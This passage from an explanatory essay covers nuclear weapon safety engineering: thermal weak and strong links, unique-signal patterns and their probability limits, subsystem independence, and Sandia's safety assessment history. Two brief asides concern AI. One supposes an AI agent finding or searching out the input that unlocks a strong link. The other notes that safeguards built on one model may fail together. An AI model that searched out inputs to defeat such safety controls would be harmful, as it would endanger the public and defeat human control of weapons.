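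The word "failure" is ambiguous here. Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2004), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Temperature Dependent Systems*, call the phrase "weak link failure" an oxymoron, because the capacitor does its job as a safety device by failing as a capacitor. A strong link can fail in two opposite ways. If it jams shut, the weapon is useless but safe. If it lets energy through without its signal, it has failed as a safety device, which is what "failure" means in the rest of this section.

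A thermal weak link has to fail at a temperature well below what the strong links and barrier can withstand, but above the hottest conditions of ordinary storage and flight, so that the weapon's capacitor keeps working in normal use. Weaver says a weapon built on ENDS typically has at least a thermal weak link, and that designers are encouraged to add others, such as parts that become inoperable when something strikes or crushes the weapon.

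### The thermal race

Wolfgang works through the argument with an imaginary weapon that does not represent any real design. A signal has to pass an internal safety switch and two strong links, which he draws as a combination lock and a padlock. It then needs an intact weak link, which he draws as an ice cream bar. He considers the weapon in ordinary handling and then in two accidents:

| | Ordinary handling | Downed power line | Power line and fire |
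|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety switch | Holds | Damaged and bypassed | Damaged and bypassed |
| Two strong links | Hold | Hold | No longer reliable |
| Weak link | Intact | Intact | Already destroyed |
| Protection comes from | All three switches | The strong links | The weak link |

In the power line accident the weapon could still detonate, because nothing has melted. Preventing detonation therefore depends on the two strong links. Wolfgang assumes that each has at most a one in a thousand chance of letting the energy through. If the failures are independent, the chance that both let it through is at most one in a million.

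In an accident that combines a fuel fire with a power line, the strong links offer what Wolfgang calls an unknown but lesser level of safety, which he doesn't try to estimate. The weak link fails before the heat softens the strong links, so it no longer matters whether they hold. Engineers call this the thermal race, and the weapon is safe as long as the weak link fails first.

In an example from Donnell's slides, the weak link, a capacitor, fails at 300°F (about 150°C) and the strong link fails at 1,100°F (about 590°C). Below 300°F the weapon is operable, but the strong link keeps energy out. Between the two temperatures both protections are in place. Above 1,100°F the strong link may let energy in, but the capacitor has already failed. The weapon therefore has at least one protection at every temperature. A part that heats up to 1,100°F must first pass through 300°F, however fast it heats.

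This reasoning assumes that the two parts are at about the same temperature, which is why Plummer and Greenwood say they should ideally sit side by side. In an invented example, both parts start at 70°F and the fire heats the strong link by 100°F a minute, so it fails after 10.3 minutes. A capacitor right beside it heats at the same rate and fails after 2.3 minutes, eight minutes before the strong link. A capacitor on the far side of the weapon, heating by only 20°F a minute, takes 11.5 minutes, so it fails more than a minute after the strong link even though its failure temperature is 800 degrees lower.

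A very severe environment is therefore not necessarily the most hazardous, as Donnell warns in his slides. A fire that engulfs the whole weapon quickly destroys a distant capacitor, but a smaller fire on one side may not. His example therefore assumes the worst case, a directional fire.

Manufacturing adds some uncertainty, because two capacitors from the same production line will not fail at exactly the same temperature. Helton and colleagues treat the outcome as a "race through time" and calculate the chance of the wrong result. For one weak link and one strong link, the probability is

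P = ∫ [1 − F_W(t)] dF_S(t)

where F_W(t) is the probability that the weak link has failed by time t, and F_S(t) is the same for the strong link. In words, one takes each moment at which the strong link might fail, multiplies its probability by the chance that the weak link is still working, and adds up the results. If the latest time at which the weak link could fail comes before the earliest time at which the strong link could, the answer is zero.

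Helton and colleagues call this the probability of loss of assured safety and distinguish it from the probability of a detonation. If a strong link fails too early, safety is no longer assured, but a detonation would still require something to supply the right energy while the weapon remained operable, which may never happen.

With several links, engineers have to decide which order of failures counts as a loss of assured safety. In a weapon with two strong links in series, the strictest definition counts a loss if either strong link fails before the weak link. This is more pessimistic than requiring both to fail first, because when one strong link fails, the other is still in place. *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems* (Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry, 2013) derives formulas for these and other definitions and includes simple cases for checking the software. In one case, all links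 have identical failure behaviour, so with one weak link and two strong links, each of the three is equally likely to fail last. The probability that both strong links fail before the weak link is therefore 1/3, and the probability that at least one does is 2/3.

A probability of one in three is far too high when the requirement is one in a million. Adding a second weak link, so that either could disable the weapon, only lowers the chance that both strong links fail first to one in six. Nearly all the safety has to come from making the weak link fail well before the strong links. Later work by Brooks, Darby and Helton, *Evidence Theory Representations for Properties Associated With Weak Link/ Strong Link Systems*, concerns these margins, in both time and temperature, for a system with one weak link and two strong links.

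### Generations of strong links

The first strong links, from the early 1970s, had the weakness the heating example illustrates. Plummer and Greenwood describe a trajectory strong link and an intent strong link that both used electrical contacts. When both were enabled, energy could pass through and charge the capacitor, which served as the thermal weak link. But the capacitor was not always close to the strong links, and they acknowledge that a local hot spot could compromise a strong link before the capacitor failed irreversibly.

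A second generation followed about ten years later. Sandia wanted simpler mechanisms with fewer parts, which would be cheaper to make and more reliable, but its main motive was safety. Strong links in the firing set (the unit that supplies the detonators with energy) controlled what happened inside that unit, but the detonator cables had to leave it and cross the barrier around the nuclear explosive package. Engineers could think of several accidents that would expose these cables, and energy might then reach the detonators without passing through the strong links. A melted capacitor in the firing set would not prevent this if the energy came from somewhere else.

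The Livermore laboratory moved one of the strong links closer to the explosive. Its detonator strong link keeps a small explosive pellet out of line with the detonator and the main charge, and rotates it into place between them only after the correct signal. This returns to the physical gap used in conventional bombs. The pellet is also the thermal weak link, so there is almost no distance between the weak link and the strong link. This strong link keeps the detonator safe even if an accident tears the firing set away from the explosive package. Two types of weapon received it, each time in series with an electrical strong link of the older kind.

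The other second-generation design, the dual magnetic strong link, has no electrical contacts, because a high enough voltage can break down the insulation of an open switch. Energy crosses it through a transformer, and only when magnetic parts have moved into position. When those parts are out of place, no substantial energy can cross, even under extreme conditions. Both magnetic strong links sat in the middle of the firing set, with a capacitor as the weak link. They went into the last new weapon to enter the stockpile before the end of the Cold War stopped further designs.

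Better designs did not improve the weapons already in service. Donnell wrote in 2011 that many safety components in the existing stockpile were still first-generation devices from the 1970s. Weaver expected the W76-1 and the B61-12, a refurbished bomb, to have more sophisticated strong and weak links.

### Passive protection

Brewer defines a passive safety feature as one that is already in a safe state and does not need to change to make the system safe. A wall is passive, while an airbag is active because something has to detect the crash and release it. He ranks inherent safety highest, which in a nuclear weapon would mean something like the removable capsule. He ranks passive safety next, and accepts active features where the physics behind them is solid.

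A strong link fits the definition of passive well because it starts out locked and only has to stay that way. A weak link fits less obviously because it has to change from working to not working. Brewer still describes it as acting passively, which seems reasonable because the heat that threatens the strong link also melts the weak link. This doesn't require a sensor to detect the fire or a battery that can survive it.

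Soon after Stevens took over the safety department, he considered an active alternative, a destruction mechanism that would deliberately detonate the weapon's chemical explosive in a severe accident or if somebody tried to bypass the weapon's controls. This would have made the weapon inoperable but scattered plutonium. He set up a small group to work out how often the public might accept this in return for better protection against a nuclear explosion. The group concluded that the target would have to be so strict that designers could not work within it. A false alarm would have caused the kind of contamination that the country had just paid to clean up at Palomares and Thule, whereas a weak link that fails when it shouldn't leaves the weapon a dud.

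Passive features also change what engineers need to know. To rely on an active device, they must specify which accidents it has to detect and show that it would still work in each of them. To rely on a weak link beside a strong link, they need to know the temperature at which each fails and have some assurance that the two will stay together and heat together. They don't need to know the fire's cause or duration, or the starting temperature, which was the puzzle at Bunker Hill. A capacitor that starts far below freezing will still reach 300°F before its neighbour reaches 1,100°F, although engineers must check that the cold has not cracked anything.

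Stevens wanted to be able to put the safety hardware on a table, state how it would behave, and invite skeptics to prove him wrong. This is realistic because there are only a few parts to defend. Brewer's criteria for a predictable safety feature serve the same purpose. They require engineers to be able to identify its critical properties, analyze and test them, reproduce them in the factory, and verify that the finished parts have them.

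The approach still requires some assumptions about the accident, and Brewer claims only that it needs as few as possible. A crash might crush the weapon in a way that separates the weak link from the strong link or shields the weak link from the heat. Designers can add barriers and more weak links to guard against such cases, but only if they foresee the mechanism. The argument also depends on an undamaged strong link staying locked. In the power line accident, where nothing has melted, the weapon is safe only if stray electricity never happens to reproduce the signal that opens the strong link.

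## Unique signals: telling intent from accident

A strong link must unlock when a crew means to use the weapon and stay locked in any accident, although intended signals and stray electricity can reach it along the same wires. In a damaged bomber those wires might touch a power line, a radio circuit or a malfunctioning computer. Spray and Cooper (1992), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, call it impractical to isolate the wires from every source of electricity in an accident. Sandia relied instead on the ENDS principle of *incompatibility*, designing the strong link to respond only to the unique signal, an input that an accident is very unlikely to produce.

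Sandia began looking for such a signal in the early 1970s. One early idea was the "forbidden format". Engineers would choose an electrical waveform that no device associated with nuclear weapons had ever used, publish it, and forbid designers to build it into anything. The idea failed because nobody could find a waveform that no designer would ever want. Engineers would also have had to show that no equipment in the weapon system could generate it when damaged. Another idea was a pair of pulses separated by a precise interval. This had the same weakness, because the intervals that occur in an aircraft depend on its components, which change with every modification. In either scheme, a single component that happened to produce the signal could defeat the strong link.

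### A maze with 24 junctions

The design Sandia adopted spreads the requirement over a sequence of events, each with one of two values, A or B. An A might be a short pulse and a B a long one. The strong link compares each event, as it arrives, with the next position in a fixed pattern cut into steel teeth. A wrong event locks the strong link, and only 24 correct events in a row unlock it.

Spray and Cooper compare this to a maze in which nobody can turn back. Every junction offers two directions, and one wrong turn ends the journey.

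All the safety comes from the order of the events, because an accident can easily produce a short or a long pulse. Suppose a damaged radio circuit touches the strong link's wires while an airman is talking. The strong link responds only to how long he holds down the transmit key, so "Yes!" and "No!" might both count as short pulses. Inputs that resemble neither A nor B have no effect.

Locking at the first error matters as much as the length of the pattern. Twenty-four coin tosses match a given pattern about once in 17 million attempts, and a strong link that stays locked after an error allows only one attempt. Suppose instead that the link can be reset, and that once every second for 30 days a fault resets it and sends it 24 random events. That makes about 2.6 million attempts and a roughly one in seven chance of unlocking it.

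The first strong link Sandia fielded allowed a remote reset, because some delivery systems needed a way to reverse the decision to arm. Its designers assumed that an electrical fault might go uncorrected for 30 days and operate the switch as fast as it could move, so they lengthened the pattern to 47 events. Later strong links use a 24-event pattern and have no remote reset.

### Unknown is not random

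A weapon system's response to an accident depends on which wires share a cable, the materials, the layout of the circuit boards and the software. All of these make some responses more likely than others. To find out which, engineers would have to test every component in every kind of accident, and test again after each modification. Spray and Cooper call these tendencies "unknown and unknowable", but insist that engineers should not treat the signals from a damaged system as random, like a series of coin tosses.

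"Random" here means that A and B are equally likely and that no event depends on any other, which is a strong assumption. An unknown source might meet those conditions, but it might also be a stuck relay that sends only As. If the pattern consisted of 24 As, the coin-toss calculation would put the chance of an accidental match at one in 17 million, but the stuck relay would produce the pattern every time.

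The engineers' solution was to choose a pattern that a random source is more likely to produce than any biased source. If they succeed, the probability that coin tosses would produce the pattern is an upper limit on the probability that an accident would, so they can calculate with coin tosses without assuming that accidents resemble them.

### The mathematics of balance

The argument is easiest to follow with a pattern of two events, an A and then a B. Suppose that a damaged circuit produces A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, and that each event is independent of the others. The chance of getting A and then B is

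p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)²

A square cannot be negative, so the chance is at most 1/4, which it reaches only when p is 1/2. This limit holds even though nobody knows p. The pattern AA has no useful limit, because its chance is p², which approaches 1 as p approaches 1.

A pattern of 24 events with 12 As and 12 Bs, in any order, gives twelve factors of each kind:

p¹²(1 − p)¹² = [p(1 − p)]¹² ≤ (1/4)¹² = (1/2)²⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸

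The independent source most likely to match the pattern by accident is therefore a fair coin, with a chance of about 6 in 100 million. A source that produces A 70 percent of the time has a chance of 0.21¹², or about 7 in a billion, which is about one-eighth of the fair coin's chance. If the pattern were 24 As, the same source would have a chance of 0.7²⁴, or about 2 in 10,000, more than 3,000 times the fair coin's chance.

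Including a single B in the pattern does not help much. Spray and Cooper consider a pattern of 23 As followed by one B. A fair coin still has only a 6 in 100 million chance of producing it, but a source that produces A 23 times out of 24 has a chance of between one and two percent. The independent source most likely to produce a pattern by accident is one that produces As and Bs in the same proportion as the pattern contains them. If the pattern has equal numbers of As and Bs, that source is a fair coin.

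Equal numbers of As and Bs are not enough if one event influences the next. The alternating pattern ABABAB... has 12 of each, but a live wire swinging back and forth between two contacts could produce the whole pattern. The designers therefore balance the transitions too. Twenty-four events form 23 neighbouring pairs, and in a good pattern the four kinds of pair (AA, AB, BA and BB) occur as equally as possible, with six each of three kinds and five of the fourth.

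Suppose the chance of an A depends on whether the previous event was an A or a B, so that the source has two unknown probabilities instead of one. Whatever their values, the chance of producing the balanced pattern is at most about 1.2 in 10 million. This is roughly twice the earlier limit, mainly because the calculation assumes that the first event is correct.

The table compares three patterns. Each entry is the chance that the source produces the whole pattern at the first attempt.

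| Source of stray events | 24 As | A and B alternating | Balanced events and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 6 in 100 million | 6 in 100 million | 6 in 100 million |
| Independent events, 70% A | 2 in 10,000 | 7 in a billion | 7 in a billion |
| Always A | Certain | Impossible | Impossible |
| Strict alternation, starting with A | Impossible | Certain | Impossible |

An engineer who considered only the fair coin would think the three patterns equally safe.

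### Choosing a pattern

Balancing the pairs protects against sources in which each event depends at most on the one before, but in real machines an event can also depend on events further back. Cooper (2002), in *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment*, explains that the designers do not try to balance groups of three as well, because dependence can take far too many forms for this to cover and because a pattern with too much internal regularity is easier for a simple circuit to generate.

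They rely on rules of thumb instead. A pattern should not have more than four identical events in a row, because natural processes tend to continue once they start. It should not repeat long stretches of itself, whether forwards, backwards or with As and Bs swapped. The As should also be grouped differently from the Bs, so that a process that happens to get the As right does not also get the Bs right. When a weapon has two unique signals, the designers also check their patterns for shared stretches.

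There are about 17 million possible patterns of 24 events. Cooper reports that only several dozen pass the first screening and fewer than two dozen remain usable after designers compare them with one another. Experienced engineers also review the remaining patterns and may reject one simply because something about it bothers them. Curt Mueller, who worked on unique signals at Sandia, explained that passing the tests was not enough because a pattern could still have weaknesses the tests had not found.

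One of Cooper's examples supports Mueller's caution. He describes a pattern that has balanced events and balanced pairs and does about as well as the patterns in service on several standard tests of randomness. Yet a common circuit for generating random-looking numbers, with only five storage elements, produces this pattern with a single error. Safety depends on how easily the equipment in an aircraft could produce the pattern, which tests of randomness don't measure.

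There is a similar reason for using only two values. Four different symbols sent once each, ABCD, carry as much information as eight events with two values, and a random source has a one in 256 chance of matching either. But if each symbol influences the next, a source could run through A, B, C and D in order, and would then match whenever it started with A, which is one time in four. Cooper calculates that the worst source of this kind has only a one in 216 chance of matching a well-chosen sequence of eight As and Bs. With only two values, each has to appear many times and be followed by different values, so no simple rule for which value comes next can produce the whole pattern.

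### Why nobody may claim one in 17 million

Cooper says that nobody may claim a probability as low as (1/2)²⁴ that an accident will unlock a strong link. That figure is a limit for independent events, and engineers cannot guarantee that an accident will produce them. An accident can also bypass the signal altogether, for instance by bending the mechanism or sending current around it. These possibilities make the strong link's probability of failure higher than the probability of a matching signal.

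As a rough guide, Cooper puts the chance of an accidental match for a modern pattern between 1.2 in 10 million and 2.5 in 100,000. The lower figure is the limit for sources in which each event depends on the one before. The higher figure, about 200 times as large, allows for more complicated dependence. It is a judgment about how bad things might get, based on examples that he and others had worked through, and no theorem guarantees it.

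The designers had allowed for this. They wanted each of a weapon's two safety subsystems, built around its two strong links, to fail in fewer than one accident in 1,000 to 10,000. Ten random events would reduce the chance of an accidental match to about one in 1,000. Spray and Cooper explain that the other 14 provide a margin for unnoticed weaknesses in the pattern, and that the choice of 24 was partly engineering judgment. Even the pessimistic figure of 2.5 in 100,000 is 40 times lower than one in 1,000. The designers wanted an accidental match to be so unlikely that engineers could concentrate on the hardware, whose failures are harder to rule out.

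Later work gave some reason to keep that margin. Cooper, Johnston and colleagues (2003), in *Unique Signal Mathematical Analysis Task Group FY03 Status Report*, found that the patterns in use were "not as invulnerable" to dependent processes as Sandia had thought, though they judged the risk from common number-generating circuits to be minimal. In their example, a fault makes every second event copy the one before it, so only 12 of the 24 events are free to vary. The chance of producing a given pattern that fits this rule rises from one in 17 million to one in 4,096. Good patterns do not fit this rule, but Cooper and colleagues warn that someone could construct a similar rule for any pattern. Cooper had already shown that adding three sine waves could reproduce one of the patterns in service.

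Allan White of NASA gives a general reason for this in the 2003 report. He represents a source of noise as a machine that moves between internal states with fixed probabilities. If the machine can have as many states as the signal has events, someone can always specify one that sends the right signal every time. Limiting the probability that noise produces the signal therefore requires limiting how complex the source can be. White concedes that a machine's complexity in his model need not correspond to the size of the physical equipment. The case for a unique signal thus depends on the claim that accidents do not create a source specialized to produce one particular pattern. That seems very reasonable for a fire or a crash, but the mathematics does not prove it.

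### One event at a time

Engineers cannot stop the events in an accident from depending on one another, but they can avoid building equipment that adds to the dependence. Cooper recounts how Stan Spray explained this with telephone calls. Suppose the word "Albuquerque" unlocks a device, and a crossed line might connect the device to a stranger's conversation. People in New Mexico often say "Albuquerque", so one crossed line might be enough to unlock it. If the device instead requires eleven separate calls, each with one letter, the lines would have to cross eleven times, with the right letter each time, to unlock it by accident.

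A roulette wheel illustrates the same point. If engineers sent the 24 events as a single message, an accident would be like spinning a wheel with 17 million sectors, one for each possible message. If the wheel were badly made, the correct sector could be enormous, and nobody could put a limit on the chance of hitting it. Sending the events separately is like spinning a wheel with two sectors, A and B, 24 times. If the correct pattern has equal numbers of As and Bs and the spins are independent, a fair wheel is the most likely to produce it, because a wheel that favors one letter is less likely to land on the other.

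Spray and Cooper derive three rules for the equipment between the crew's controls and the strong link. It must transmit each event separately. It must treat every event the same way, without counting earlier ones. And it must not store any information about the correct pattern.

They suggest testing for stored patterns by asking which components would have to change if the weapon used a different pattern. Any such component contains some information about the present one. A damaged computer with the pattern in its memory might send it by mistake, and probabilities based on coin tosses would not apply. The strong link must embody the pattern, but its steel teeth can only check a signal, not send one.

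Spray and Cooper recommend keeping the crew's copy of the signal on a separate object, such as a plug-in memory or a card, that stays physically apart from the system until somebody inserts it. Crews in training and technicians testing the wiring use a different signal, because a complex system might capture the real one and still hold it when someone later connects a live weapon. The test signal has a deliberately regular pattern that breaks the rules for a real one.

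If all the equipment follows the three rules, engineers only have to show that the signal source and the strong link respond safely in an accident. They do not have to predict how the wiring and computers between the crew and the weapon will behave.

The rules are hardest to follow for the trajectory strong link, whose signal depends on the weapon's flight. Onboard equipment must generate or release that signal when it senses the right conditions, so the sensors and the command that launches or releases the weapon become critical to safety. Cooper adds that the steps of a flight often happen in a fixed order, which makes the resulting events dependent. He also notes that without human intent, such a signal is difficult to distinguish from an accident. Sandia's safety engineers therefore spent many years pressing for two signals that both begin with a person's decision.

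### Shortcuts that create dependence

Other engineers repeatedly tried to make the signal more efficient or more reliable, often with techniques that are good practice elsewhere. Cooper warns in *Communication techniques for safely transmitting and verifying unique signals* that assumptions from normal operation can be misleading in an accident and encourage complacency.

When digital equipment arrived in the 1980s, communications engineers wanted to pack several events into one computer word or message. A single stray message could then deliver several correct events at once. After a long review, three Sandia directors wrote in September 1989 that the system had to send the 24 events of each intent signal as 24 separate messages. Twenty-four short messages are a trivial load for a modern data link.

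Error-correcting codes deliberately add information that makes the parts of a message depend on one another, so that a receiver can reconstruct parts damaged by noise. If such a code covers the whole pattern and an accident produces some of the events correctly, the receiver may fill in the rest. Even a weak dependence makes an accidental match more likely. Cooper considers equipment that forces every sequence to contain equal numbers of As and Bs. This leaves about 2.7 million of the 17 million possible sequences, so the chance of hitting the right one at random is about six times as high.

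Encryption has a similar drawback. Encryption equipment usually processes data in blocks, and if a block contains several events, one stray block may decrypt into all of them. Spray and Cooper permit encryption and error correction within a single event, since an accident could easily produce that event anyway, but they forbid any processing that links two events.

Keyboards were the most tempting shortcut, because nobody wants to type 24 or 47 letters under pressure. In one design, the crew pressed eight keys and a computer expanded them into 47 events. This reduced the number of patterns the equipment could send from about 140 trillion to at most 4.3 billion. The lost patterns were useful because most stray signals are wrong, and a wrong signal locks the strong link safely. A computer that can send only signals resembling the right one removes many chances for the link to lock.

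Analysts defended the eight-key design by calculating a risk of about 2 in 10 billion. They assumed that a fault would press each of 16 keys independently and with equal probability. Cooper instead used the keypad's layout to make a few assumptions about which keys a fault would involve and in what order, and got about 4 in 1,000. He does not claim that this figure is correct either, but both sets of assumptions were compatible with what anyone knew about accidents, and their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

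In another design, five keystrokes produced the signals for both strong links. Cooper analyzed the software and found that it discarded most of the information in the keystrokes, so about one in 32 possible entries would have operated both links. Nobody had intended this, and the complexity of the program had hidden it.

Adding checks did not help. Cooper describes a proposal in which software had to pass 429 tests before it would transmit any event. Its designers calculated the probability of passing them all by accident as one half to the power of 429, or about 7 in 10¹³⁰. But the computer recorded the result of every test in the same bit of memory. If that bit stuck at "passed", the software would pass all 429.

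### A signal without a secret

The pattern of a unique signal is normally fixed and unclassified. Keeping it secret would not make a fire or a short circuit any less likely to produce it. Like the signal itself, the precautions at the crew's controls are meant to guard only against accidents. Spray and Cooper recommend features such as seal wires to stop someone from sending the signal by accident, and specify that these are for a "friendly fiddler", not a determined adversary.

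The probabilities in this analysis all apply to a source that is not trying to send the signal. A bias towards A makes the balanced pattern less likely because nothing corrects the bias when the pattern calls for a B. A person who knows the pattern and can reach the strong link's input will almost certainly send the right 24 events, and the strong link will unlock as it would for an authorized crew. The same would be true of an AI agent that could find out or search for the input it needed. Stopping someone who intends to operate the weapon requires a code that the person does not have, and the unique signal was not designed to serve as one.

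## Independence and the evidence for one in a million

Sandia's designers aimed for each of the two safety subsystems built around a weapon's strong links to fail in no more than one accident in a thousand. Multiplying the two probabilities gives one in a million, which is the Walske limit for accidents. Nobody can run enough tests to check that figure directly, so the claim that a weapon meets the limit depends on whether the two subsystems fail independently.

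### How many tests it would take

Suppose engineers expose n copies of a safety device to the same accident conditions and none of them fails. If each has a probability p of failing, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that p is below a given limit, they need so many tests that a device exactly at the limit would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

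(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

| Limit on the chance of failure | Tests needed for 50% confidence | Tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 700 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 700,000 | About 3 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | About 700 million | About 3 billion |

Brewer gives the 700 figure for a single subsystem, and the others follow from the same formula. All of them hold only if no test fails. A single failure would raise the 3,000 to about 4,700.

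Wolfgang roughly estimates that verifying one in a million would take "tens or hundreds of thousands" of parts. That is too low for 95 percent confidence, since 100,000 tests without a failure would give only about 10 percent. But he argues that the tests would use up far more parts than the factories would ever make for the weapons, and the need for even more parts strengthens that argument.

Showing that a failure probability is no more than one in a thousand would take about three thousand tests for just one set of conditions. Testing each of the 64 possible sequences of accident hazards at a single intensity would take 192,000. Engineers therefore do not measure even the one-in-a-thousand probability. Brewer says that they "assert" it on the basis of physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment.

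### When the multiplication holds

Donnell sets the minimum at three safety subsystems, usually one for normal environments and two for accidents. All three protect the weapon in normal conditions, and multiplying their one-in-a-thousand failure probabilities gives one in a billion. The one-in-a-thousand target for each subsystem therefore yields both of Walske's limits, provided that the subsystems fail independently.

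The general rule for two failures, A and B, is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Engineers may replace the last term with the ordinary probability of B only if the failure of A does not make the failure of B more likely. This is much harder to accept for accidents than for coins and dice, because an accident that breaks one subsystem is probably severe, and a severe accident is more likely to break the other.

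Suppose that one accident in a hundred is severe enough to give each subsystem a one in ten chance of failing, and that neither fails in milder accidents. Each subsystem then fails in one accident in a thousand, as intended. But both fail in one severe accident in a hundred, which is one accident in 10,000, or a hundred times the limit. The subsystems share no parts and neither affects the other, so only the severity of the accident links their failures. Because an average of one in a thousand is not enough, Brewer (2009), in *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety*, states the condition for all abnormal environments. He adds that the multiplication "requires great confidence" in the independence achieved.

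Common-cause failures also raise the risk. Suppose that each subsystem fails in one accident in a thousand, and that 1 percent of the first one's failures come from events that also defeat the second. The probability that both fail is then

(0.01 × 10⁻³) + (0.99 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The total risk is 1.1 in 100,000, or eleven times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the shared 1 percent. Adding a third subsystem that the same events also defeat would leave the risk at about one in 100,000. If the shared portion were 10 percent, the risk with two subsystems would be about one in 10,000. The shared portion would have to be no more than about 0.1 percent to keep the risk below two in a million.

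Testing could not easily establish such a small percentage. To show with 95 percent confidence that the second subsystem fails in no more than one in a thousand of the accidents in which the first fails, engineers would have to observe about 3,000 failures of the first. At one failure per thousand accidents, this would take about 3 million simulated accidents, as many as they would need to test the one-in-a-million claim directly. Multiplying the two subsystems' failure rates reduces the number of tests only if engineers have some other reason to believe that the subsystems fail independently.

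Engineers in other fields have been wrong about this. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke up in flight, and the fragments disabled all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems. The aviation community had considered a triple failure impossible, so the crew had no training for it. (AI safeguards that rely on the same underlying model may likewise fail together.)

### Making failures independent

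Statisticians normally check independence against data, but few weapons have been in accidents. Brewer (2014), in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, quotes a statistics textbook that says calling events independent without such data is "a necessarily subjective endeavor". He defines two things as independent if learning the state of one gives an observer no information about the state of the other. Since engineers cannot observe independence directly, he asks them to give specific reasons to expect it, based on how the subsystems work, when they operate and what separates them.

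He gives two examples of what they have to guard against. In one, a maintenance worker following a faulty procedure leaves three identical valves open. In the other, lightning strikes a system, and one part shorts, another burns, another melts, and a fourth moves to an unsafe position. Using different valves might have helped in the first case, since one faulty procedure would be less likely to apply to all of them. Using different parts would not have been enough against the lightning, which damaged each part in a different way. Guarding against that requires distance or a barrier between the parts.

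Brewer therefore lists several ways to encourage independence besides using two types of mechanism. The subsystems can use different materials, respond to different forms of energy, sit in different places and require different actions from the crew. Separate teams can design them, and reviewers can look for connections both teams missed. He also extends the test for stored signal patterns. If engineers would have to modify both safety features to change the enabling signal or energy, the two may depend on something in common.

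Fire is the obvious common cause of failure for a pair of strong links, because it can soften both. Plummer and Greenwood would therefore ideally give each strong link its own weak link, but limited space often prevents this. If both strong links rely on the same capacitor, safety in a severe fire depends on that one part, and engineers have no second factor of one in a thousand to multiply by. Wolfgang credits the weak link in his imaginary fire with the full one in a million. That may be reasonable if the capacitor melts long before either strong link can weaken, but the justification is then the temperature margin rather than the multiplication.

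### Principles and probabilities

Sandia's engineers could instead have tried to calculate the risk for the whole weapon using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They would have listed the ways something could go wrong, estimated how likely and harmful each would be, and combined the estimates. Stevens became disenchanted with such numbers in the late 1960s, when military contractors were presenting fault trees that ended in probabilities like 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, which no accident data could have supported. He and Don Gregson, a colleague at Sandia's Livermore site, negotiated an agreement not to assign probabilities in nuclear safety analyses.

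Tom Brumleve, the leading safety specialist at Livermore, favored more calculation. He wanted Sandia to estimate the safety of stockpiled weapons statistically, using their test results. He also wanted the government to set a national level of risk and divide it among deployed weapons, nuclear tests and other activities. Stockpile data would have helped estimate safety in normal environments. But a circuit board that has passed every routine test may still char in a fire and connect the wrong circuits, as Sandia's burned boards had shown.

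Stevens supported PRA for some other uses. In 1969 he suggested that the Atomic Energy Commission build a probabilistic model of each operation with nuclear weapons, so that it could compare the risks and decide where to spend money. The suggestion stalled in the bureaucracy for several years, but Stevens went on promoting PRA for the rest of his career. PRA is better suited to comparing risks because vehicle accidents are common enough to count, and a planner choosing between two ways of moving weapons mainly needs to know which is safer. If an error affects both estimates equally, the comparison may still be right.

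An early Pentagon study that Weaver describes put the chance of a stored weapon detonating accidentally during its lifetime at one in 10 million. For weapons loaded onto aircraft, it put the chance of an accidental explosion within a decade at one in five for hydrogen bombs and 100 percent for atomic bombs. No such explosion has ever happened, so the last figure looks far too high. But the study correctly found that flying the weapons was much more dangerous than storing them, as the later accidents at Palomares and Thule confirmed.

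Sandia's assurance by design principle is strong where probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is weak, because the argument from the thermal race covers even fires that nobody has thought of. But the argument does not quantify the remaining risk. A weapon with a tenth of the permitted risk and one with ten times the permitted risk could follow the same principles and be supported by much the same argument. A government also cannot use the principles to decide whether it is better to improve a strong link or take bombs off aircraft.

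In practice the two approaches overlap. Donnell describes engineers using fault trees to find parts whose failure would compromise safety, so that factories can control those parts more strictly. This use of the trees doesn't rely on uncertain numbers. Weaver adds that computer models now simulate a wide variety of accidents, and that physical tests calibrate the models and cover some environments too complex to model accurately.

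### Assessors who do not design

Because the case for safety relies so much on judgment, it matters who judges it. Donnell says that a weapon's designers have the sole responsibility to "prove the design is safe", while everyone else challenges them. He also admits that every design falls short in some respects of the perfection that "assured safety" implies.

Challenging a design can be uncomfortable. In 1967 the Livermore weapons laboratory was preparing Project Gasbuggy, a nuclear explosion meant to release natural gas underground in New Mexico, and planned to disable a mechanical safety feature before lowering the device into the hole. Bob Reed, who represented Sandia on the safety study group, objected, and the test had to wait while Livermore changed the equipment so that the feature could be disabled underground. Livermore's test director attacked Reed personally and asked Jack Howard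 of Sandia to remove him from such groups. The request failed. It helped Reed that the people he had annoyed worked for a different laboratory.

Brumleve criticized his own laboratory in an internal memorandum called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", in which he pointed out that Sandia assigned far more people to assessing reliability than to safety. Managers recalled it and kept a single copy in a permanent file. Stevens thought the memorandum was unfair to Sandia, but he acknowledges that someone could accuse the managers of suppressing dissent. Even so, in February 1968 Howard called a meeting that Stevens believes was Sandia's first management review of nuclear safety, and he invited Brumleve.

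Later accounts trace independent assessment to the safety department that Sandia set up that July. Wolfgang calls it the Independent Safety Assessment Group, and Brewer dates the present assessment department to 1968. But Stevens recalls that none of the groups in his department had the job of assessing or certifying the safety of Sandia's designs. Its design safety group developed and promoted new ideas and advised the projects, while the managers who designed the weapons remained responsible for safety. Some senior managers apparently saw the department as a "conscience" or "police", but Stevens says he never asked his staff to act as either.

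By 2018 the arrangement was much more formal. According to Brewer, the assessors have their own funding, report directly to Sandia's executives and can challenge any aspect of a weapon's safety at any point in its life. A designer whose schedule they upset cannot cut their budget or write their performance reviews. He advises them, among other things, to be tactful, never question anyone's intentions and have a thick skin. The biography in *Evolution of the Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Design Safety Principles* identifies Brewer as one of these assessors, so his account is an insider's description of how the system should work.

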